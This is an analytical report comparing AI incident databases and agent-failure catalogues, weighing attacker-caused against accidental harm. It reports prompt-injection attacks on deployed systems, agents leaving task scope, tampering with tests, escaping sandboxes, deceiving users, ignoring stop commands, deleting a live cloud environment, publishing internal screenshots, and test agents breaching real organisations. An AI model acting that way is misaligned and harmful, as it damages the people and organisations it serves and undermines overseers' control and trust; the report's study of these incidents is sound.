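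AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, far more than any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built the system to do harm or a user had misused an ordinary one, because the reports did not identify the underlying model. Both acts are intentional, so at least 24% of the sample involved intentional harm. Hoffmann still concludes that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. The counts for the six mechanisms add up to more than 200 because an incident can have several.

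Hoffmann treats unclear cases as unintentional. This rule matters most for cases that could be either harm by design or integration harm, such as when nobody outside a company can tell whether it foresaw how a scheduling program would affect its staff. The rule doesn't affect the 48 cases, where the wrongdoer's identity, rather than the intent, was unclear.

Most of the unintentional incidents that Hoffmann describes have little to do with careless settings. They include a program that wrongly predicted reoffending almost twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones, crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and at least eleven wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. A company could have set every password and permission correctly and still caused these accidents. The study therefore supports the claim that AI systems often cause harm without anyone acting maliciously,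 but not that misconfiguration causes more harm than attackers do.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The tracker uses a language model to read the reports attached to each incident and choose labels for it. Mylius (2025), who created the tracker, presented it as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. One label classifies intent as "intentional", "unintentional" or "other", so 51% intentional does not mean that the remaining 49% were unintentional. Another puts the incident into one of seven areas of risk, such as "malicious actors" or "AI system safety, failures, & limitations".

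An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors and 22% to system failures. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents from 2025. Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors across all years, 329 (77%) involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. If those 426 incidents were 35% of the total, there were about 1,200 incidents, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up roughly 27% of them.

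The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The overall picture has barely changed. The Initiative now describes about half of all incidents as intentional. Malicious actors are still the largest area, and fraud and manipulation still make up the vast majority of it. The Initiative's timeline shows that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and manipulation.

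The only published test of these labels is small, so their reliability is hard to judge. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and classified them independently. They then settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared the agreed labels with those chosen by eight language models. Every model matched the agreed labels for the cause of the incident clearly more often than the two reviewers had initially matched each other.

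That is encouraging, but the score for cause combines three labels: who or what was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. The timing label is easy to get right, since only 2% of all incidents happened before release. Each model made ten judgements about intent. A model that usually gets a quarter of such judgements wrong would have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right, so even a perfect score would not rule out a substantial error rate. The researchers call the study a pilot and plan a larger one.

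The test also can't detect errors in the reports themselves, because the reviewers were told to use only those reports. If a newspaper wrongly blamed a fraudster for a software fault, the reviewers and the models would presumably all have labelled the incident intentional.

The labels for legal risk under the EU's AI Act were much less reliable. Four of the eight models matched the reviewers' labels less often than chance would predict until the researchers clarified the instructions. The tracker's share of incidents in the "high risk" class has also changed, from 35% in the earlier version to 26% now. Since 35% of 1,200 and 26% of 1,600 are both about 420, either almost none of the 400 added incidents were high-risk or the model has moved some older ones to another class. The share for intent was about half in both versions.

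### Why the two readings disagree

The years covered explain part of the difference. Hoffmann's random sample came from the whole database, including its many older incidents, before the recent wave of fraud cases had fully arrived. The MIT figures give a rough estimate of this effect. Hoffmann reports that editors added 279 incidents between the beginning of 2025 and the study's completion. If the earlier version of the tracker had about that many incidents from 2025, then 57% of them, or about 160, involved malicious actors. That leaves about 270 malicious incidents among some 940 older ones, so a sample from before 2025 would show a malicious share of about 28%, compared with 35% for the whole collection. The estimate is imprecise because editors sometimes add an incident years after it happened, but it suggests that dates alone can't explain the disagreement.

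The labels differ too. In the MIT tracker, 51% of incidents were intentional but only 35% were in the malicious area, so at least about 16% of all incidents were intentional without being classed as the work of malicious actors. Some of these may be deliberate harm that fits better under another heading, such as discrimination or misinformation. In others, the model may have used "intentional" for a deliberate action whose harmful result nobody wanted. For example, a police officer runs a facial-recognition search on purpose but doesn't intend to arrest the wrong person, so Hoffmann would count a wrongful arrest as unintentional.

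The tracker's 35% is probably the better figure to compare with Hoffmann's result, because both refer to people who mean to do harm. Hoffmann found that at least 24% of incidents involved intentional harm and that most incidents were unintentional. A true share of about 35% would fit both findings, so the two sources don't contradict each other on this comparison.

A similar problem affects failures, which make up 45% of Hoffmann's sample but only 22% of the tracker's incidents. Hoffmann counts biased results as AI failures, while the tracker has a separate area for discrimination and toxicity. The tracker also allows only one area per incident, whereas Hoffmann can record a failure alongside another mechanism. Suppose a fraudster's advert containing a deepfake (a realistic fake video of a real person) gets past a social network's automatic checks. Hoffmann could record both misuse and a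 failure, but the tracker would list the incident under only one area.

The study doesn't report how many incidents it classified under Hoffmann's rule for unclear cases, so we can't tell how much the rule adds to the difference. The language model can label an incident "other" when the intent is unclear, so the two methods could give different answers even if they started from the same articles and agreed on every obvious case.

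The date of the analysis matters more now that deepfake fraud has grown. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved in incidents. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to all three combined. In the MIT tracker, systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of all incidents.

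That half includes fake nude pictures, political videos and other uses with no financial motive, so the share of deepfake fraud is smaller. The tracker's fraud area, at about 27%, includes scams without a deepfake. In Atherton's batch from mid-2026, 27 of 148 incidents, or 18%, were scams and impersonation, and a few of those concerned supporting infrastructure, such as software that hides fraudulent websites. Deepfake fraud is therefore probably somewhat less than a quarter of the incidents, though its share varies with what the editors have recently researched.

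It is also unclear how much of the rise in fraud reports reflects a rise in fraud. Mengesha and colleagues note that the number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely the technology is used, and how often each use does harm. They tried to separate these factors for deepfake scams but could not determine the trend. Attackers don't say how many people they have targeted, and few people report a scam that failed. Atherton told Booth that more press scrutiny explains part of the overall increase in incidents. Cheap, convincing deepfakes make a real increase in fraud very likely, but the database can't show how large it is.

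### Attacks on people and attacks on AI systems

In nearly all of the malicious incidents, people used AI as a tool against others without breaking into anyone's AI system. The finding that malicious actors cause 57% of recent incidents therefore doesn't show that companies should mainly protect their AI systems against outsiders.

The tracker's malicious area had 97 incidents outside fraud and manipulation. Even if all 97 had been attacks on AI systems, they would have made up only about 8% of the total, and most were probably something else, such as political propaganda. The 8% is a rough limit because the tracker may have put some attacks on AI systems in another area.

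Hoffmann found that most of the attacks on AI systems in the database took place in experiments and did no real harm. In one, researchers showed they could make a Tesla accelerate and steer into oncoming traffic. In another, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal details from its training data. When attacks did lead to harm, the attackers were often users who wanted to get around a chatbot's safeguards to misuse it. Under the current guidelines, a demonstration that harms nobody normally counts as an issue, so the experiments would no longer qualify as incidents.

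Real attacks on deployed systems do occur. Atherton's batch has a group of 11 incidents involving AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and it includes at least three of them:

- Someone hid instructions in a Brazilian court petition to manipulate an AI system.
- Attackers took over well-known Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot.
- A user reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that led a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

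The group also includes at least three cases in which criminals used AI for hacking or phishing, and at least three with no attacker. In one of the cases without an attacker, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite commands to stop. These numbers are far too small to give a reliable ratio, but they are very different from the tracker's 57% for malicious actors. Catalogues limited to agents are more informative about how deployed agents go wrong.

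### Careless exposures that the database misses

The database's rules exclude many accidental exposures of data. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employees' data through a flaw in ordinary access controls. If no AI component caused the exposure, it isn't an AI incident, even if the company collected the data for AI. The same rule would also exclude the forgotten storage folders in the Australian breach reports, even if an AI company had owned them. The rule is reasonable for a database about harm from AI, but it leaves out much of the carelessness that a company deploying AI has to worry about.

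Other exposures qualify in principle but never reach the editors. If an office assistant sends the salary list to the wrong colleague, who deletes it, the company has no reason to tell a journalist. The same is true when an employee pastes source code into a chatbot without permission, which Verizon's monitoring data suggest is becoming common. Such cases occasionally become public. The database includes one at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, where a radiology research project reportedly used patient data in AI tools without authorisation. Editors could add it because the institution had published a notice to its patients.

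The guidelines also make it easier for deliberate acts to qualify. A scam can count as an incident once the deceptive material reaches its target, before any money changes hands. A chatbot's wrong answer usually counts only if someone relies on it or it has some other harmful consequence. A service failure that inconveniences thousands of users doesn't count without evidence of more serious effects. These rules make sense because an attempted fraud can be distressing and trivial software errors happen all the time. But as a result, the database includes some unsuccessful frauds while leaving out many harmless mistakes.

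### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 17,100 events in August 2026. Language models, rather than volunteers, select and classify the events from news coverage. The monitor also includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it earlier in 2026, hazards accounted for 5,312 of its 14,530 entries.

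The OECD's software accepts some careless exposures that the AI Incident Database would probably reject. ClarityCheck, a service that searches for people by their faces, left more than 9 million facial images open to the internet because its cloud storage was misconfigured. The software classed this as an incident caused by a malfunction of an AI system. Security researchers also found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that would have let attackers steal users' data. The software classed the flaw as an incident because the researchers had demonstrated it, whereas the AI Incident Database would normally file it as an issue. When deepfake adverts used the image of a Polish businessman, the software attributed the harm to Meta's failure to block them, so the OECD's collection can record a system failure where another collection records fraud.

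The AI Incident Database's raw counts are a poor basis for percentages. The software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a later lawsuit or follow-up can create a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the American entries from 2025 for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

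Combining the collections can reduce duplication, but someone still has to decide which accidents concern AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures, merges records from both databases and a third archive into 1,901 incidents. Its instructions for screening the OECD's entries exclude generic IT failures, which could again remove a case like ClarityCheck's open storage.

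## Counting agent incidents with and without an attacker

The general databases are little help to a company that wants to know how its own agent might go wrong, because so many of their entries are about deepfake fraud. Several catalogues from 2026 concentrate on AI agents. Wang and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents (86%) that had harmed real people or organisations. In a larger collection, the Agent Incident Registry, the closest equivalent figure is 34 of 81 (42%). Much of the gap probably comes from how each catalogue treats attack campaigns and criminals who run their own agents.

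### From 253 reports to 199 incidents

Wang and colleagues built a catalogue of events for their ROGUE-AI project. An event qualified if an agent's action did harm or achieved an attacker's goal, and if it was first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Attacks that researchers had only demonstrated could also qualify if the target was a shipped product and not a research prototype.

AI agents did most of the collecting. They ran six rounds of web searches, which yielded 253 incidents, not counting duplicates and events that didn't fit the rules. Another agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's own account of the failure or a victim's post. It confirmed 168 records as they stood and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records conflicted with their sources and seven remained unconfirmed,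 which left 244 verified incidents. Three in ten records needed a correction, so a catalogue that copies news stories without this check probably contains many small errors.

Of the 244 incidents, 199 were eligible for the main catalogue. The researchers left out incidents in which the vendor's infrastructure failed, those in which a malicious owner got what they wanted from the agent, and those that nobody could reproduce without training a model. These rules suit a project that rebuilds incidents to test their causes, but they remove some attacks from the count.

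Two language models from different companies then labelled each incident independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed best on who the adversary was, if there was one, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the researchers also read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the adversary and root-cause labels in all of them. This supports the labels, but even if 5% of them were wrong, a sample of 30 would show no errors about one time in five.

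### Demonstrated attacks and harm in the wild

Wang and colleagues sorted the 199 incidents by type of evidence. They give the split between attackers and accidents for the two largest groups. The figures in the other two rows come from subtraction from their totals, assuming every attack campaign had an attacker.

| Evidence | Incidents | Attacker | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 10 | 62 |
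| Attack demonstrated by researchers on a shipped product | 89 | 88 | 1 |
| AI developers' own evaluations | 28 | 1 | 27 |
| Attack campaigns described in threat reports | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 199 | 109 | 90 |

Attackers were involved in 55% of the cases in the catalogue, but in only 14% of those that harmed someone outside a test. Prompt injection accounts for most of the difference. It was the method in 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks and in 2 of the 72 real-world incidents.

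The types of harm also differ. The demonstrated injections mostly disclosed data (44 cases) or changed systems without authorisation (27). In the wild, the most common harm was data loss (32 incidents), followed by disclosure of data and containment breaches (10 each). In a containment breach, an agent gets out of the environment meant to confine it.

The most common root cause in the wild was a wrong target. In 23 of the 72 incidents, the agent acted on the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount. Unchecked authority, which was also the label for the publication of internal screenshots, caused another 21. These 44 incidents, 61% of the total, are the closest to ordinary carelessness, because separate credentials or a request for approval would probably have prevented many of them.

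In 10 other incidents the agent overreached, which can mean leaving the scope of its task, tampering with tests or escaping a sandbox. In 7 it broke an explicit instruction. Nobody attacked these agents, but blaming only a bad setting would be misleading, so the "no attacker" category includes more than carelessness.

Several things could explain why researchers demonstrate so many attacks that rarely turn up as harm. Vendors may fix the flaws researchers report before criminals use them, in which case the demonstrations helped prevent the harm. Attackers may have easier ways to make money, or the attacks may succeed without the victims noticing. The catalogue can't separate these explanations, although the ten campaigns in threat reports show that attackers do try.

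### How far the 86% can move

The 86% figure depends on excluding two groups that contain attacks: the ten campaigns from threat reports and the 45 verified but ineligible incidents.

| Incidents counted as harm | No attacker | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild only | 62 of 72 | 86% |
| Also the 10 attack campaigns | 62 of 82 | 76% |
| Also the 45 excluded incidents, all treated as attacks | 62 of 127 | 49% |

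The last row is an extreme case, because the 45 excluded incidents include failures of vendors' infrastructure, which are often accidents, and some of the 45 may have harmed nobody. If all 45 had been harmful accidents instead, the share without an attacker would be 107 of 127, or 84%.

A figure between 76% and 86% seems most relevant to a company worried about its own agent. Campaigns against other people's agents are the kind of threat it faces, and some of those campaigns presumably did harm. The company can learn little about its own agent's permissions from cases where the agent's owner is a criminal.

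Labelling errors could lower the figure somewhat further. Wang and colleagues had a model relabel the 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, and it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. If the other six were all attacks mislabelled as accidents in the catalogue, the share would fall from 86% to 78%, or to 68% with the ten campaigns included. The agreement is weaker than 66 out of 72 suggests, because so few incidents had an attacker that two labellers guessing in the same proportions would agree on about three-quarters of them. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.68.

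Accidents would still be the majority under each of these corrections. The catalogue has 10 harmful attacks and would need 52 more for attacks to equal accidents. Whether that many are missing depends on who reports incidents and which ones they report.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, press stories and court records, and merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates. Each record must have a source and a word-for-word quotation from it. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

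On Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the catalogue's public site, a researcher's demonstration that harm was possible is "recorded, never counted as harm" unless a real party suffered real consequences.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
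| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records but only 5 of the 184 with real harm. This is the same pattern as in the Texas catalogue, but here people assigned the labels instead of language models. One curator made or settled the labels, and a second person then reviewed every record. Because the reviewer could see the existing labels, the review doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed independently.

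Many of these records don't concern an agent's own actions. In some, a person acted on a chatbot's answer, and in others the AI system was the target. Kumar and colleagues therefore use a narrower set of 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of the 81 that involved real harm, 34 (42%) were safety failures with no adversary, 44 were attacks in the wild, and 3 came from disclosures or demonstrations.

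Adding robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines that don't use generative AI brings the number of harmful cases to 124. All 43 added cases were safety failures, so the share without an adversary rises to 77 of 124, or 62%. Accidents are therefore a majority of the harmful cases in this registry only if machines such as self-driving cars count as agents.

Part of the difference from the 86% in the Texas catalogue comes from scope. The registry has a category for misuse, and the researchers searched threat intelligence, so the 44 attacks probably include criminals who used agents as their own tools. Wang and colleagues exclude those cases and keep attack campaigns in a separate group. Counting both groups as harmful attacks lowers the catalogue's 86% to 49%, close to the registry's 42%. The dates may matter too, since the registry goes back to 2022 and most of the accidents in the Texas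 catalogue are from 2026. Only an incident-by-incident comparison of the two lists could show how much each difference contributes.

### Lists that leave attackers out

Other collections cover only failures without an attacker, so they can't show what share of incidents involved one. They do show what the failures they cover look like and where reports of them come from.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from reports that Anthropic published about its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that publishes less would have fewer entries, regardless of how its agents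 behaved.

METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. It found both in 25 of the 44 incidents. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. These incidents are accidents in the sense that no person intended harm, but they have little in common with human oversights such as forgetting to close a folder. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

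The largest body of evidence on everyday failures comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report software problems. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 of these reports, known as issues, from the pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed them to 789, and human readers confirmed 547 as safety failures. The study excludes attacks because it defines safety as the absence of unintended harm during benign use.

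In 221 of the 547 issues (40%), the agent broke an instruction or constraint. It performed destructive operations, such as deleting working code, in 134, got around access controls in 100, and leaked secrets in 44. An issue could have several of these labels, which helps explain why broken instructions are so much more common here than in the Texas catalogue. That catalogue lists one cause per incident, and a broken instruction or constraint is the cause in only 7 of its 72 incidents.

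Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures as high or critical in severity. Data loss resulted from 170 and a security breach from 101. People are more likely to write up a serious failure than a trivial one, so these numbers don't mean that most failures are serious. The issues also come disproportionately from a few popular tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

A count from the security company Cyera needs more caution because the company has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) identified 344 relevant cases from 7,246 public records, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), also from Cyera, belongs to a series promoting the company's Agent Guardian product.

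The 188 cases are 55% of the 344, but this may not be the share without an attacker, because the other 156 were not necessarily attacks. Some of them may have done no direct harm. The numbers for the three categories of damage (59, 22 and 137) add up to 218, which matches neither total. Halamish and Tokarev also write that malicious actors caused the most harmful results, but they give no figures. Their count adds examples of agents deleting data and running up bills, but it doesn't show what share of the harm was accidental.

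### The rise in 2026

Wang and colleagues' catalogue contains 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. For incidents with an attacker, the corresponding numbers are 50 and 59. Per month, accidents became about seven times as frequent and attacks about 40% more frequent. Halamish and Tokarev saw a similar jump, from 27 cases between January and November 2025 to a much higher level from December onwards. They link the jump to the spread of coding agents in companies.

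The rise in actual accidents was probably less steep. Al Hasan and Biswas found hundreds of failures in GitHub issues from 2025, a year for which the Texas catalogue has 13 incidents without an attacker. The monthly number of failure labels in their data roughly doubled between June and July 2025, then fluctuated without rising steadily until the study ended. Developers were evidently losing files to agents well before 2026, but few of these cases drew enough attention to enter a catalogue.

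Press interest can distort a trend in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public attention brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, while failures that have become routine get less coverage. The 2026 total also includes incidents from developers' own evaluations. At least 14 of the 77 incidents without an attacker must come from these evaluations, because the whole catalogue has only 63 such incidents from other sources.

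None of these catalogues records how many agents were in use or how many tasks they completed. If use had grown twentyfold, a sevenfold rise in accidents would mean the accident rate had fallen. For the same reason, Kumar and colleagues warn against reading their registry as a failure rate.

### Who reports what

The owner of a deleted database usually finds out quickly and may complain in public. If an agent sends a copy of the data to a stranger, the original stays in place and the owner may never find out. Data loss is the most common harm in real incidents, while disclosure is the most common result of demonstrated prompt injections. The attacks researchers have demonstrated are therefore largely of the type that victims would find hardest to notice.

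Researchers publish attacks whether or not anyone has been harmed. In the Agent Incident Registry, one research site, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. None of the 75 involved real harm. Excluding them would raise the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, even though the number of such records would stay the same.

Accidents can stay hidden too. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who discovered that an agent had set up an oversized database only when a $2,400 bill revealed it six months later. Confidentiality may also prevent professional developers from publishing what happened, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered reports of agents' misbehaviour from the social network X. Its collection favours dramatic behaviour witnessed by technically skilled people who like to post. Halamish and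 Tokarev believe, partly from conversations with Cyera's customers, that exposures of data and secrets are heavily under-reported.

Excluding the 32 incidents of data loss, the Texas catalogue has 40 incidents, and at least 30 of them had no attacker. The visibility of deletions therefore doesn't fully explain why most of the catalogue's incidents had none.

There is some evidence that the catalogues miss many incidents, though nobody knows how many. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with the word "agent" in their titles in two public archives, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. One had 16 such incidents and the other had 20, with 6 appearing in both. If the archives had sampled independently from the same pool of incidents, that pool would hold about 53 (16 × 20 ÷ 6), of which the two archives together contain 30. But both rely on press coverage and tend to include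 the same famous cases, so 53 is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate also excludes incidents that the press never covered.

The more unequal the reporting of accidents and attacks is, the more it distorts the share of accidents. The Texas catalogue has 62 harmful accidents and 10 harmful attacks, so the true numbers would be equal if an accident were 6.2 times as likely as an attack to become known. Also counting the ten campaigns from threat reports as harmful attacks would lower that factor to 3.1.

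Several small disadvantages can together produce a factor of six. Mengesha and colleagues count six filters between a harm and its entry in a database, and the biases at each one multiply. If an attack were about a quarter less likely than an accident to get through each filter, it would be about one-sixth as likely to appear in the database. Australian organisations showed a much smaller gap in how quickly they noticed attacks and errors, but those figures cover only breaches that somebody eventually found.

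Even if the catalogue missed nothing, attacks and accidents would do equal harm in total if the average harmful attack did 6.2 times as much damage as the average accident. In the Australian breach reports from late 2024, the average attack affected about 120 times as many people as the average human error. The agent catalogues have no comparable figure, and it is hard to compare the damage from a deleted database with the damage from a stolen one. The catalogues' counts are reasonable evidence that agents often do harm with nobody attacking them, but not that accidents do most of the damage.

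## Agents that published, deleted or entered data with no attacker

Wang and colleagues counted 62 harmful incidents without an attacker, using labelling models to decide in each case that there was none. Several well-known recent cases show how hard that decision can be. Coding agents put their employers' screenshots on public web pages. An agent at Amazon reportedly deleted part of a cloud service. Agents taking part in hacking tests got into the systems of real organisations. Nobody seems to have wanted any of these results, but the cases differ in what the agent chose, whose settings were wrong, and whether the victim could have distinguished the event from a crime.

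### Screenshots in public repositories

In September 2026, researchers at a security company found more than 13,000 internal company images that anyone could view on GitHub. Their report, Glow's *PixelLeak*, traces the images to developers at over 300 organisations, including a Fortune 500 travel company, one of the world's largest technology companies and a leading AI laboratory. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, puts the number of organisations at 343.

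The agents were doing routine work. A programmer who changes the look of a screen normally submits the change for review by colleagues, who want to see screenshots from before and after. GitHub lets people attach images to a review request in a web browser, but coding agents work by typing commands, and there was no command for attaching an image. Many agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them.

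Glow reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model. The researchers asked it to change the colour of a header in a test version of the game Minesweeper and to show that the result was acceptable. The agent worked out that GitHub would not show reviewers images stored in a private repository, and it took the task to mean that it should not add extra files to the project. It therefore created a new public repository, which met both requirements. In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent considered whether the reviewers could see the images but didn't mention who else could. A single laboratory example can't show how often agents do this, but here the agent did it without a hidden instruction or an unusual request.

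Some of the 13,000 images were sensitive. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen, and the agent published screenshots with a utility company's billing records. Images from a financial services firm showed its treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two recordings walked through the firm's system for moving money. Other images showed product features weeks or months before release, which would mainly interest a competitor.

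Neither Glow nor Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that anyone misused the images, so on present evidence the case is an accidental exposure. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody misused them, because a stranger can download a public image without the company noticing. The manufacturer's pictures were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

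Companies were unlikely to find the images with their usual checks. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, while security teams normally watch the company's official account. Automatic scanners look for passwords and personal details in text, so they miss the same information in an image.

It is less clear how many of the exposures an agent chose. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At one payments company, four employees each had a gitshot repository. Glow found that at several large organisations the agent had discovered the tool and started using it. Elsewhere the developer may have installed it, in which case a person chose the method and the agent followed it.

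Agents at one software vendor began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen of them had saved the method as a "skill", a stored set of instructions for later tasks, so publishing became standard procedure and agents no longer had to work out how to do it. They uploaded over a thousand images and recordings, along with written summaries of unreleased features.

Which setting was wrong is also debatable, because the agents worked with permissions that the developers needed. Glow's researchers recommend configuring agents so that they can't work unattended, and having the security team control that configuration. By that standard, letting the agents run alone was a misconfiguration. But a busy developer who has to approve every command might well approve the one that published the pictures, since the reviewers need to see them. A rule that stops the agent only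 when it is about to make something public would interrupt people less and catch this mistake.

The affair could be counted as one incident, because the agents all made much the same mistake for the same reason, or as 343, because each firm lost control of its own data. The choice has a large effect on small catalogues. If Wang and colleagues' set of 72 real-world incidents lists the affair once, listing it once per firm would raise the share of incidents without an attacker from 86% to 98% (404 of 414).

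### Exposures in which no agent chose anything

Many AI companies have exposed far more data in more ordinary ways. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* that 302.ai, a service that sells access to AI models, exposed 17.6 million files, including private AI chats and business documents. That is about 1,350 times the number of images Glow found. No agent decided to publish those files. The people whose chats became readable had used an AI system, but any company that stores customers' files could have a similar leak.

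Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, exposed private data, but no agent published it. The security company Wiz found that the site's database had no working access rules, so outsiders could read and change its contents. These included about 1.5 million keys that agents used to log in, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote the site's code, so an AI system may have helped cause the exposure by producing a site without a safeguard.

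Sometimes a person decides to publish. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets built with AI coding tools such as Lovable and Replit, and that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Employees without training in software or security can now build an internal tool in an afternoon and put it online without access controls. Most of the 380,000 were presumably meant for the public, so the 5,000, or 1.3%, better measures the problem. AI tools made these exposures easier, much as cheap web hosting did earlier.

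These exposures need different safeguards. A company can find an open database by regularly scanning its own systems, because the database stays open until somebody closes it. An agent that publishes a file creates a new exposure during ordinary work, perhaps in an account the company doesn't scan. Preventing that requires a limit on the agent or a check when it publishes. Safer default settings would help with apps that employees build, because those employees may not know there is a setting to change.

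### Amazon's outage and its coding agent Kiro

Everyone broadly agrees on what happened with the screenshots, but Amazon and the press disagreed about what caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December. According to people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used, and Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it.

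Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The company said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool or with commands typed by hand. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

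These accounts can both be true. The newspaper's sources described what the agent chose to do, and Amazon described the permissions that allowed it. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious choice by Kiro would have prevented the environment's deletion. The same is true of the Replit agent's deletion of a live database belonging to one of Replit's customers.

Amazon's comparison with other tools is correct in that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but it doesn't show that a person was likely to. An engineer who knows that customers depend on a system has good reason to look for a less drastic repair. If agents choose deletion more often than engineers do, permissions that were tolerable for engineers become dangerous for agents. Finding out would require comparing how often each chooses deletion in the same situation, and neither Amazon nor the newspaper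 offered that comparison.

Each explanation also serves someone's interests. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame a setting rather than the product, while an agent wrecking its maker's own cloud service makes a better story than an engineer with too many permissions. Amazon's response to the outage is more informative than its wording. It began requiring a second engineer to review access to live systems, which guards against both excessive permissions and bad decisions, whether by a person or an agent.

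Neither Amazon nor the newspaper suggested that there was an attacker, so their dispute doesn't change the share of incidents without one. It does affect how accidents are divided between misconfiguration and agent error. The two accounts don't conflict, but a catalogue that allows one label per incident can record only one of them.

### Agents under test that entered real systems

AI developers and security researchers test how well models can hack, partly to learn how dangerous a model would be if malicious people used it. These tests should involve only practice targets, but in 2026 several agents reached real organisations instead.

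The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that earlier that week it had found an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

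At that point the public didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). It later said that the agent that hacked Hugging Face had also breached other services (Moon, 2026). In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. The agents had also used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

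In September, OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The company said it had found no evidence that the agents accessed any individual's medical or criminal records. The Australian government opened an investigation. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Medicare case offline, and in 14 of 15 sessions, agents used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area. A saved sign-in is therefore a plausible explanation, but the reconstruction can't establish what happened on the real portal.

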